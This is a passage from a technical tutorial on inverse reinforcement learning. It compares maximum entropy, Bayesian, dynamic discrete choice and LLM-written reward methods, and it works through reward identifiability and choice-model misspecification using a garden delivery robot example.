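For 3 features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and an error of 1 (when the highest possible return is 10), this comes to about 2,900 in the worst case. The figure doesn't depend on the number of states, which matters for tasks with too many states to list.

Choosing a reward by its margin works poorly when the observed behaviour is imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues point out that often no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. In the robot example, an optimal agent is willing to use both routes only when $w = 2$, and the margin is then zero.

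### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability to every path instead. If $f_\zeta$ lists the total of each feature along a path $\zeta$, then

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and one more unit of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the observed behaviour. The formula gives the most spread out of these, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

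To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the paths people actually took. Let $\tilde f$ be the average features of those paths. The average log-probability and its slope are

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\ln Z(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The second term of the slope comes from differentiating $\ln Z$, which multiplies each path's term in $Z$ by $f_\zeta$ and divides the sum by $Z$. The result is the average feature values that the model predicts. The slope is zero at the best fit, so the predicted averages equal the observed ones there. When each action has only one possible outcome, $L$ has no local maxima below its global maximum, so following the slope uphill leads to the best fit.

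In the garden, the observed robot tramples the bed on 27% of trips. The algorithm starts by guessing a penalty of $w = 2$, for which the model predicts a rate of 50%. That is too high, so the algorithm raises the penalty. With a step size of 4, the first two updates raise $w$ to 2.92 and then 2.98, where the predicted rates are 28.5% and 27.3%. The penalty settles at 3.0.

A city has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the ends of the paths, adding up the exponentiated returns of all the paths that could follow each state. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The algorithm then works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the predicted features.

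Scoring whole paths gives different predictions from Boltzmann choice when there are several decisions in a row. Suppose three routes from A to B have equal returns, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model predicts that each route gets a third of the trips. Boltzmann choice splits the trips evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Its prediction depends on how the roads branch, even though the driver has no reason to prefer any route.

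The taxi study tested how much this matters. It covered 25 drivers over 12 weeks and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The researchers trained on 20% of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403, given the start and destination of each:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72% | 43% |
| Maximum margin | 75% | 47% |
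| Boltzmann choice | 77% | 50% |
| Maximum entropy | 79% | 53% |

The gains over the other two inference methods are statistically significant but modest, and even the best model missed a good part of the route on nearly half the trips.

Rawat and Rust explain that the 2008 method counts randomness in the environment as part of the entropy, which biases the model towards risky choices. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with the maximal causal entropy model, which counts only the randomness of the agent's own actions.

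### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Both methods so far return one set of weights, however little data there is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer states in advance how plausible each reward is (the *prior*), and the agent's choices then update those probabilities:

$$P(w\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{data}\mid w)\,P(w)$$

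Suppose the resident has seen only ten trips, seven with the detour and three across the bed. To keep the arithmetic short, let $w$ be a whole number from 0 to 6. With $\beta = 1$, each value of $w$ gives a probability $p$ of taking the detour, and the probability of the observed trips is proportional to $p^7(1-p)^3$. The table shows the result for two priors. The even prior gives all seven values equal probability. The sceptical prior represents someone who doubts that the robot avoids flowers at all. It gives $w = 0$ a probability of 50%, and the probability halves each time $w$ increases by 1.

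| $w$ | Predicted detours | Even prior | After ten trips | Sceptical prior | After ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 14% | under 0.1% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 1% | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 25% | 13% | 42% |
| 3 | 73% | 14% | 55% | 6% | 47% |
| 4 | 88% | 14% | 18% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 98% | 14% | 0.1% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Both observers now consider 3 the most likely value and have nearly ruled out 0. But their average estimates still differ, at 2.95 and 2.59, and the sceptic thinks 2 is almost as likely as 3. After 100 trips with 73 detours, each would assign 3 a probability of more than 99.9%, given that the list contains only whole numbers.

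Data do not always outweigh the prior so quickly. If all ten trips had been detours, every increase in $w$ would improve the fit, and a method without a prior would give no finite estimate. With the even prior, a $w$ of 6 would get a probability of 47%, but only because 6 is the largest value on the list. An observer who sees the probability concentrate at the edge of the prior's range should widen that range, or find a situation where the robot chooses the same option less consistently.

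When a reward function has many weights, there are too many possible reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's method samples them with a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo) that visits each one in proportion to its probability. The method is slow on large problems because, for each new reward function it tests, it must work out what an agent with that reward would do. It also uses the Boltzmann choice model, so it has the same problem with branching routes.

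In Bayesian terms, the margin method implicitly assumes that some rewards are more likely than others. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. This prior may suit a maze with one exit, but it is less suitable for a driver who weighs many small drawbacks.

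### Dynamic discrete choice

In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the noise in behaviour comes from influences the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to the entropy model if the hidden influences are independent extreme value draws with mean zero and a standard scale, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. The same reward function then produces the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour under both models, so we cannot tell which is correct from states and actions alone.

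The economists' contribution is mainly a set of ways to make the fitting cheaper and to measure its precision. Their original algorithm, the *nested fixed point*, has two loops. The outer loop tries different weights, and for each trial the inner loop solves the agent's entire planning problem. Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. They first estimate how often people take each action in each state, and then use the fact that these frequencies reveal differences in value:

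$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

The first estimate of $w$ used this equation, with the observed 73% and 27% on the left and $w-2$ on the right. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the shortcut replaces the repeated planning with a few systems of linear equations that need solving only once. The resulting estimates are less precise because the estimated frequencies are noisy. A later method by Aguirregabiria and Mira alternates between updating the weights and updating the choice probabilities. If it converges, it is as precise as the nested method and requires less computation.

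Both approaches normally require a model of how actions change the world, which economists estimate from the same records. Rawat and Rust describe newer methods that avoid a separate model by using the recorded transitions directly, but these methods assume that people's expectations match what tends to happen. If the robot's map wrongly shows a long detour, such a method would mistake the robot's error for indifference to flowers.

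These are standard statistical estimates, so they have standard errors. For the garden, the standard error of $w$ is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of trips and $p$ is the share of detours. Seven detours in ten trips give an estimate of 2.85 with a standard error of 0.69. With 73 detours in 100 trips, the estimate is 2.99 and the standard error falls to 0.23.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the same pattern holds for entropy-based methods in general when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so ten times the data cuts the error by a factor of about three. If no reward of the assumed form fits the expert exactly, the result still holds, and the estimate approaches the best available fit. However, the error measure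 gives little importance to combinations of weights that barely affect behaviour, and the data may leave those combinations largely undetermined.

### Rewards written as code

In the methods described so far, a person usually chooses the features and the algorithm fits their weights. Neural networks can learn the features too, but the result is hard to read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the whole reward function as a Python program.

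The language model is first given states from expert demonstrations and writes a set of programs meant to assign high numbers to these states and low numbers to states reached by an agent acting at random. Each program gets a fitness score for how well it separates the two. The search then repeatedly selects programs, favouring the fitter ones, and prompts the language model to repair them, given their code and some of the states they scored wrongly. Where necessary, a reinforcement learning algorithm also trains an agent on the best program so far. The agent's runs are added to the non-expert examples, which exposes programs that reward the wrong thing.

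The researchers tested this on 20 levels of BabyAI, a simulated grid world with instructions such as "go to a red ball". Eight expert runs per task were enough for the programs to rank the expert states in unseen runs above the others. Agents trained on the programs succeeded 92% of the time on a combined set of tasks, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. The comparison method, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for passing as the expert. Agents trained this way succeeded 31% of the time with 2,000 expert runs per task.

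On a level where the task is to open a door at a given location, GRACE's program outperformed the true reward, 100% to 39%. The true reward is given only for success, while the programs can also reward progress.

Two details make the BabyAI results less impressive. For both methods, the researchers treated only the last state of each expert run as good, which gives the search information about which states count as success. The language model's training data may also have included solutions to published levels. To check this, the researchers built three new levels. On one, GRACE's agents matched agents trained on the true reward, but with a success rate of only 9%. On another, GRACE's agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. No agent solved the third. The evidence that the method works on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weak.

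Sapora and colleagues also tried simulated walking robots, where each reward took about 2,000 calls to a language model. For a four-legged robot, the better version scored 6,085, close to the 6,239 from the true reward. For a humanoid, it scored 5,921, while GAIL scored 6,521 from 200 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's posture.

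The main advantage of writing the reward function as a program is that people can inspect it. One such program, written from demonstrations of setting a timer on an Android phone, gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 once the digits match. According to a comment in the code, this counts as success even if the timer has not started. Anyone who wants a running timer can see the problem before training an agent.

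A reward function written as readable code can still be hard to interpret. In the program for a one-legged hopping robot, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of two numbered sensor readings, because expert states "are typically negative". But the line below the comment adds twice the reading, which lowers the reward when the reading is negative. Another line penalises positive values, so the program favours values near zero for both readings. Anyone who relied on the comments would misunderstand the reward. Even the intended rule is only a statistical difference between the expert and the learner, with no clear connection to hopping. The search can also miss part of the task. On a level that required opening two doors in order, it often produced a reward that ignored the order, though one well-chosen counterexample could fix this error.

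### Choosing a method

| Method | Demonstrations | Need for a model or simulator | What people can read | Uncertainty about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Worst-case number grows with the features, not the states | To find the best policy for every guess | Weights, which may be misleading | Not reported |
| Maximum entropy | About 1,850 trips in the taxi study | Transition probabilities and a list of states, in its original form | Weights | Not reported in its original form |
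| Bayesian | Works with very few, but the prior then matters | To predict behaviour under every reward it tests | A distribution over weights | Full distribution |
| Dynamic discrete choice | Enough to estimate how often people take each action | Usually a model estimated from the same records | Weights | Standard errors |
| GRACE | 8 per task in BabyAI | To collect counterexamples and train the final agent | A program | Not reported |

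With ten trips on record, the resident should use the Bayesian method, because a single estimate would not show how uncertain it is. With thousands of trips, the prior hardly matters, and maximum entropy or dynamic discrete choice is faster. GRACE is most useful when nobody knows which features to include and the states are easy to describe in text or symbols. An observer could also have a language model propose the features and then fit their weights statistically, which would add the measure of uncertainty that GRACE lacks.

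A standard error or a posterior distribution covers only the uncertainty that remains if the features and the choice model are right. The resident's standard error of 0.23 after 100 trips assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and that each step has a reward of exactly $-1$. Other combinations of rewards would produce the same 73%, and observing more trips through the same garden would not rule them out.

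## Finding out what the behaviour leaves undetermined

If a perfectly optimising delivery robot always takes the detour, we can infer only that its flower penalty $w$ is at least 2, so we can't predict from this behaviour alone what it will do if the detour gets longer. With a 9-step detour, for example, the robot will cross if $w$ is below 6 and go round if $w$ is above 6.

A reward that the data cannot single out is *underdetermined*, or "partially identifiable" in the literature. Rawat and Rust list this among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share. In a simple case from *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

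Noisy choice gives more information but doesn't remove the problem. The earlier estimate of $w = 3$, from a robot that goes round on 73% of its trips, assumed that each step costs exactly 1. If each step costs $c$, the detour beats crossing by $w-2c$. With $\beta$ at 1, a rate of 73% shows only that this lead is about 1, and the reward for the delivery has dropped out of the calculation altogether. The table gives four rewards that fit, with the share of detours each predicts:

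| Cost per step $c$ | Flower penalty $w$ | 5-step detour | 7-step detour | 9-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 73% | 5% | under 0.1% |

### Changes that behaviour cannot reveal

*Potential shaping* pays the agent early and takes the payment back later. Every state gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the reward becomes

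$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the only state with a nonzero potential is a garden gate, whose potential is 10. Entering the gate then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. If the agent leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that 10 to 9, and the two cancel. Waiting at the gate gains nothing either, because each step of waiting subtracts 1, and over an endless wait these discounted losses total 9. The change shifts the return of every route from a given starting point by the same amount, so it gives the agent no reason to behave differently.

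For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, the bonuses and penalties in the altered reward no longer cancel. The penalty for leaving now counts for only 5, so passing through the gate seems to be worth 4. Waiting there forever brings a total penalty of only 1, so it seems to be worth 8.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step of an endless task is also a form of potential shaping, so we cannot infer the constant from behaviour. The earlier robot example was different because the task, and with it the reward, ended at the door. Longer trips therefore collected more reward at +1 per step, which gave the robot a reason never to reach the door, while −1 did not. Adding a constant leaves behaviour unchanged only if the robot keeps receiving it after the delivery.

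*Next-state redistribution* concerns steps with an uncertain result. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either result averages 1, and so does a reward of 20 for A and −18 for B. The agent chooses before it knows the result, so only the average affects its choice. If the action later always leads to A, the agent receives 1 under the first reward and 20 under the second. An observer who inferred the wrong reward would then misjudge the action's value by 19, nearly twice the value of a delivery.

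Events that never happen are an extreme case. Every move in the garden succeeds, so the robot's recorded behaviour is compatible with any reward for slipping off the path into the flowers. That reward starts to matter once ice on the path makes slipping possible.

Behaviour does not determine the *scale* of the rewards when the agent's noise level is unknown. Suppose the robot gets 10 for a delivery, −1 for a step and −3 for flowers. With $\beta$ at 1, it goes round the flowers on 73% of its trips. Doubling all three rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves its behaviour exactly the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore fixes the noise level at 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units.

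The scale of a reward function doesn't affect how one agent ranks its options, but it matters when someone adds up several people's rewards, as with the ten residents, or adds a new term to an inferred reward. For example, a noise penalty of 2 equals a fifth of the reward for a delivery on one of these scales and a tenth on the other.

### How much an observer can recover

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour under either the Boltzmann model or the maximal causal entropy model determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, provided the observer knows the noise level, the discount factor and the transition dynamics. Cao and colleagues studied the entropy model in 2021 for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and the wider result builds on a 2023 paper by Skalse and colleagues. Kang proves that the entropy model matches the economists' model under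 suitable scaling, so the result also applies to economists' estimates.

Neither change alters the ranking of policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent. With unlimited data and the right choice model, the inferred reward therefore ranks every policy correctly there, including those the agent never used.

The set of rewards that fit is nevertheless very large. Shehab and colleagues restate Cao and colleagues' description of it for tasks of fixed length:

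$$r_t(s,a)=\ln \pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of state $s$ at time $t$, including the entropy bonus. For any choice of these values, the formula returns a reward that produces the observed policy. In a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 time steps, the behaviour supplies 800 log-probabilities, but there are 800 rewards and 200 values to find, so 200 numbers remain free.

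Setting all the values to zero leaves just the logarithm of the policy, which is the simplest reward that fits the behaviour. In the garden, this reward is −0.31 for choosing the detour (the logarithm of 0.73), −1.31 for choosing to cross, and 0 for everything else. It has no terms for flowers, steps or deliveries, but the rewards for the two choices still differ by 1, which is the detour's true lead over crossing.

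Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this substitute reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. They warn that it generally fails when either changes. In the garden, for example, a reward that doesn't count steps can't account for a longer detour.

An observer can predict how an agent will behave after it loses an option. Suppose the robot can also stay at its depot, for a return of 0. With $w = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, it takes the detour on 72.7% of trips, crosses on 26.8% and stays put on 0.5%. If someone closes the detour, the ratio between the other two stays the same, so the robot will cross on about 98% of trips. The observer can work this out from the old frequencies alone. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every reward that fits the old behaviour also gives the same prediction in tasks with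 many steps, where the agent has to plan again after, say, a platform drops an option or a clinic restricts its menu of treatments.

The behaviour of a robot that optimises perfectly reveals much less about its reward. A robot with $w = 3$ and one with $w = 20$ both always go round, so their records are identical. If someone then closes the detour, the first will cross for a return of 4, while the second will stay at the depot rather than accept −13. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, some rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour but rank the other policies differently.

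An observer can recover even the set of optimal policies only if the agent sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. A robot with $w$ at exactly 2 might always go round the flowers out of habit, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it prefers to. An agent's mistakes are therefore useful evidence, and an observer learns more about $w$ from a few careless trips through the flowers than from a perfect record.

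### When the environment or the discount factor changes

Skalse and Abate's theorems on transfer cover all three choice models. They use the STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, even slightly and in a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state it reaches next.

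Even a tiny change in the discount factor can make a large enough potential outweigh everything else in the reward. Suppose the discount factor falls from 0.90 to 0.89. A gate with a potential of 10 now seems to be worth 0.1, which hardly matters. But a potential of 1,000 fitted the old behaviour just as well, and it makes the gate seem to be worth 10, as much as a delivery.

Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in dynamics with a slippery grid whose edges wrap round. A robot that tries to move right lands on the square to the right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Two rewards with the property they describe are:

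| Where the robot lands | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 0 | 3 |
| Directly left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | 0 | −3 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for the other two directions, so they produce the same behaviour. Once the floor is dry and every move succeeds, a robot with Reward 1 goes right and a robot with Reward 2 goes left.

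These theorems describe the worst case. They show which rewards the data fail to rule out, but not how often an algorithm would return one as strange as Reward 2. Skalse and Abate show that building in a preference for simple rewards does not restore the guarantee by itself. If two rewards that fit the data are 1 apart, at least one of them is 0.5 or more away from whatever reward the algorithm returns, and that one might be the true reward. An assumption about the true reward is not enough by itself either, because the set of rewards that fit is this wide whatever the true reward is.

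The two assumptions can work together. If the true reward belongs to a restricted class and the algorithm searches only that class, the misleading alternatives may all lie outside it. For example, no two reward functions that reward only a single transition differ by potential shaping, so the theorem about discount factors doesn't apply to them. The assumption can also be probabilistic. If the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to the class, any guarantee that holds within the class holds with at least 95% probability.

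Limiting the size of rewards also helps. If no single step can have a reward above about 20 or below about -20, the gate's potential cannot be much above 20, and a change of 0.01 in the discount factor makes the gate seem worth only about 0.2.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, not the next state, rules out next-state redistribution when it is used alone. But Skalse and Abate point out that this restriction still allows redistribution combined with potential shaping. Someone can apply potential shaping and then average the added reward over the next states, using the old transition probabilities. The resulting reward depends only on the state and the action and fits the old behaviour, but it may be wrong once the probabilities change.

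### Observing the agent in several environments

Changing the environment can also supply the missing evidence. Suppose the observer also watches the robot when the detour is 7 steps long, and the robot takes the detour on 27% of those trips. The 5-step detour gives $w-2c=1$ and the 7-step detour gives $w-4c=-1$. Only $c=1$ and $w=3$ satisfy both equations.

The method also works for next-state redistribution. If the action that led to A half the time now leads there three-quarters of the time, it still averages 1 under the even reward but 10.5 under the lopsided one. Cao and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate summarise, showed that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in this way for rewards that depend only on state and action.

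Without that restriction, the observer cannot detect potential shaping however many environments they try, provided that the discount factor stays the same. The shaping is also harmless in all of these environments, because it shifts the value of every policy equally whatever the dynamics. It causes problems only when someone uses the reward with a different discount factor. The observer may not know the original discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known, because identifying it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

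The calculation also assumes that the agent has the same reward in both environments and knows that the environment has changed.

### Choosing informative tests

An observer who can arrange the environment should look for arrangements where the remaining candidates predict different behaviour. Suppose a perfectly optimising robot has a $w$ between 2 and 10 and loses 1 unit of reward per step. One trip with a 9-step detour shows whether $w$ is above or below 6. If $w$ is below 6, a 7-step detour shows whether it is above 4. If $w$ is above 6, an 11-step detour shows whether it is above 8. These two trips narrow the range of possible values from a width of 8 to a width of 2. Repeating the original detour would not narrow it, however many trips the observer watched.

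With a noisy robot, the test also has to produce enough of both choices to count. Suppose the true values are $c=1$ and $w=3$, and the observer already has 100 trips with the 5-step detour. The standard errors in the earlier section show how precisely another 100 trips would measure the cost of a step:

| Length of the new detour | Trips on which the robot goes round | Standard error of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
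| 7 steps | 27% | 0.16 |
| 9 steps | 5% | 0.13 |
| 11 steps | 0.7% | 0.21 |

Lengthening the detour makes the penalty for each step matter more to the robot's choice, which improves the estimate up to a point. But at 11 steps, the robot takes the detour less than once in 100 trips, so the estimate depends on whether the observer happens to see it do so. The best length depends on the values the observer is trying to find, so it makes sense to start with a moderate change and use the result to choose the next test.

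The simulated mouse also needed this kind of test, with levels that separate the cheese from the dish. Narrowing a distribution over a language model's possible rewards also relies on finding cases where those rewards differ.

### Restricting the reward

When new tests are impossible, the observer must rely on assumptions. Economists usually choose one action in each state and fix its reward, often at zero. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy, and prove that exactly one reward function then fits the behaviour. Fixing the penalty for each step at 1 serves the same purpose in the garden.

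The method returns a single reward whether or not the assumption is true. If the true penalty for a step is 2, the flower penalty is 5 rather than 3, and the observer will expect the robot to take a 7-step detour on 27% of trips when the true figure is 5%. Some assumptions are easier to defend, such as that a customer who buys nothing gets an immediate reward of zero, which may be reasonable. Sometimes separate data record the actual rewards for certain actions, and the observer can use those.

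Another option is to limit the reward to a few features, but this works only if the recorded situations vary those features separately. The garden has only two unknown weights, but one decision cannot determine them, because raising $c$ by 1 and $w$ by 2 together leaves the behaviour unchanged. The fast convergence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove doesn't solve this, because their error measure ignores this combination.

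Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because every time step can have its own reward. They assume, among other things, that the reward changes rarely. In the task with 10 states, if the reward never changes, there are only 40 rewards and 200 values to fit to the 800 log-probabilities. The data then outnumber the unknowns, but adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the behaviour.

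Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends the last period backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starts another period. They prove that this finds the fewest changes in the reward that can explain the behaviour, and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For the delivery robot, the algorithm might divide the year into months when the tulips are up and months when the bed is bare.

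The dates it finds are provably the earliest possible, so a reward that changes just as rarely, but later, may fit equally well. And if the robot's concern for the flowers grew gradually through the spring, a reward with a few sudden changes would describe it poorly.

Their other assumption is that a few unknown features, with weights that vary over time, can express the reward at every time step. If the rewards for each time step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank exactly is hard in general, so the researchers use convex approximations, which are easier to solve but may not find the true minimum. In several grid worlds, they report rewards that are easier to interpret and transfer better than those from existing methods. The features remain partly arbitrary, because different sets of features can produce the same rewards if the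 weights change to match.

We can apply Occam's razor by choosing the reward that changes least often or the one that uses the fewest features, but these can be different rewards for the same behaviour. Shehab and colleagues note that there is no general agreement on how to choose among the rewards that fit, and that the choice often depends on what the reward will be used for.

### Keeping every reward that fits

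An observer can also estimate the whole set of rewards that explain the behaviour, rather than choose one, and make only the predictions that hold for all of them. Shehab and colleagues describe recent research as moving towards estimating this set. For example, if $w$ is between 2 and 10 and someone opens a 4-step path round the flowers, a perfectly optimising robot will take it whatever the exact value of $w$. With a 9-step detour, the robot's choice depends on $w$, so the observer should leave the prediction open and run a test.

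Suppose the robot has to choose a route now, and the range of 2 to 10 for $w$ describes how much the residents mind trampled flowers. One cautious rule is to pick the route with the smallest worst-case regret. With a 7-step detour, going round loses at most 2 (if $w$ is 2), while crossing could lose 6 (if $w$ is 10), so the robot should go round. With a 9-step detour, either choice could lose 4, so the two routes tie under this rule.

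This result depends on the upper limit of 10, which did not come from behaviour alone. If the limit were 100, the rule would also send the robot on the 9-step detour. The transfer theorems imply that, without any restrictions, the candidates may agree on very little after the dynamics change. Keeping the whole set of candidates is therefore most useful alongside reasonable restrictions and a few well-chosen tests.

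Bayesian methods also keep the whole set and assign each reward a probability. But any record from the original garden is equally probable under all four rewards in the first table, so even after a million trips their relative probabilities are the same as in the prior. An observer who began by thinking a step cost of 1 twice as likely as a step cost of 2 will still think so after the analysis.

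## Checking the assumption about how the agent chooses

The earlier estimate of $w = 3$, for a delivery robot that takes the 5-step detour on 73% of its trips, assumed that the robot's $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same record gives $w = 4$, because a less reliable robot needs a stronger reason to take the detour as often. Both pairs of values fit the record perfectly, but if building work lengthens the detour to 9 steps, the robot should take it on 5% of trips under the first pair and 27% under the second.

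The observer has kept the penalty for each step at 1 and the reward for a delivery at 10, so only the flower penalty can change to compensate for the change in $\beta$. This is therefore different from the harmless rescaling of rewards described earlier.

A choice model is *misspecified* if it differs from how the agent chooses, and every simple model of people is misspecified to some extent. For example, the standard models assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, but psychologists have long found that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and weigh losses more heavily than gains. An observer therefore needs to know how wrong the choice model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

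### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

One might hope to infer the choice model from the behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns an agent's reward into its behaviour a *planner*. It includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly what the agent does in every situation still has to split that behaviour into a planner and a reward, and there are many ways to do it. For a robot that always takes the detour, they include:

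- The robot loses reward for trampling flowers, and its planner finds the route with the highest return.
- The robot has the opposite reward, and its planner finds the route with the lowest return.
- The robot has no preferences, and its planner outputs the detour whatever the reward is.

Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour. Watching the robot in more gardens doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the robot does there. By contrast, a second garden was enough to settle the uncertainty about the step charge.

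These explanations all predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants forecasts can ignore the problem. It matters to anyone who wants to help or change the agent. For example, if an engineer increases the flower penalty of a robot that minimises its reward, the robot will trample more flowers. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward. Since every reward fits the behaviour, the helper can't rule that reward out.

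When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose we have such a program for the true pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the agent's policy. A few extra lines turn that policy into a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero. A few different lines turn it into a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, paired with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. These empty explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the true one, however short that is. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

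Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity fails to pick out the true pair even if the explanations are nearly equal in length.

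The result depends on the programming language, since in a contrived language the true pair could be a single symbol. The argument covers languages in which the extra steps are short to write, which includes most ordinary ones. A more promising reply is to look at how the program works as well as its length. If the shortest description of the robot's behaviour runs a route planner on three numbers, then a planner that "ignores its reward" still contains that route planner and those numbers, and an observer who can read the program may find them.

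### Adding knowledge about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call *normative assumptions*, which observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

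The noisy choice model already assumes that $\beta$ is positive. Reversing the signs of $\beta$ and of every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without this assumption the record cannot rule out a robot that prefers lower returns. The assumption is reasonable for most agents, but anyone who doubts it needs evidence from outside the record.

Partial knowledge of the planner can provide that evidence. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She has a full house, so she will win unless Bob has the one stronger hand, but his confident play suggests that he might. Alice may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is probably stronger. Her call fits both explanations, but reading her decision procedure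 could show which one is right. The observer would need to know what the quantities inside the procedure represent, which is easy for a robot whose engineers wrote the planner and much harder for a person's brain or a trained network.

Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Evans and colleagues inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, at the same time as preferences, but someone first had to decide which biases to look for. Shah and colleagues tried a more general method in 2019. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), the method learned biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect. A bias can even help if its type is known. Hong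 and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues in which an observer who knew how a demonstrator was irrational could infer the reward better than from an optimal demonstrator.

### Mistakes that do no harm

In practice, most observers pick a standard choice model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define "close enough" in two ways. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes are harmless by each standard, given unlimited data and an unchanged environment:

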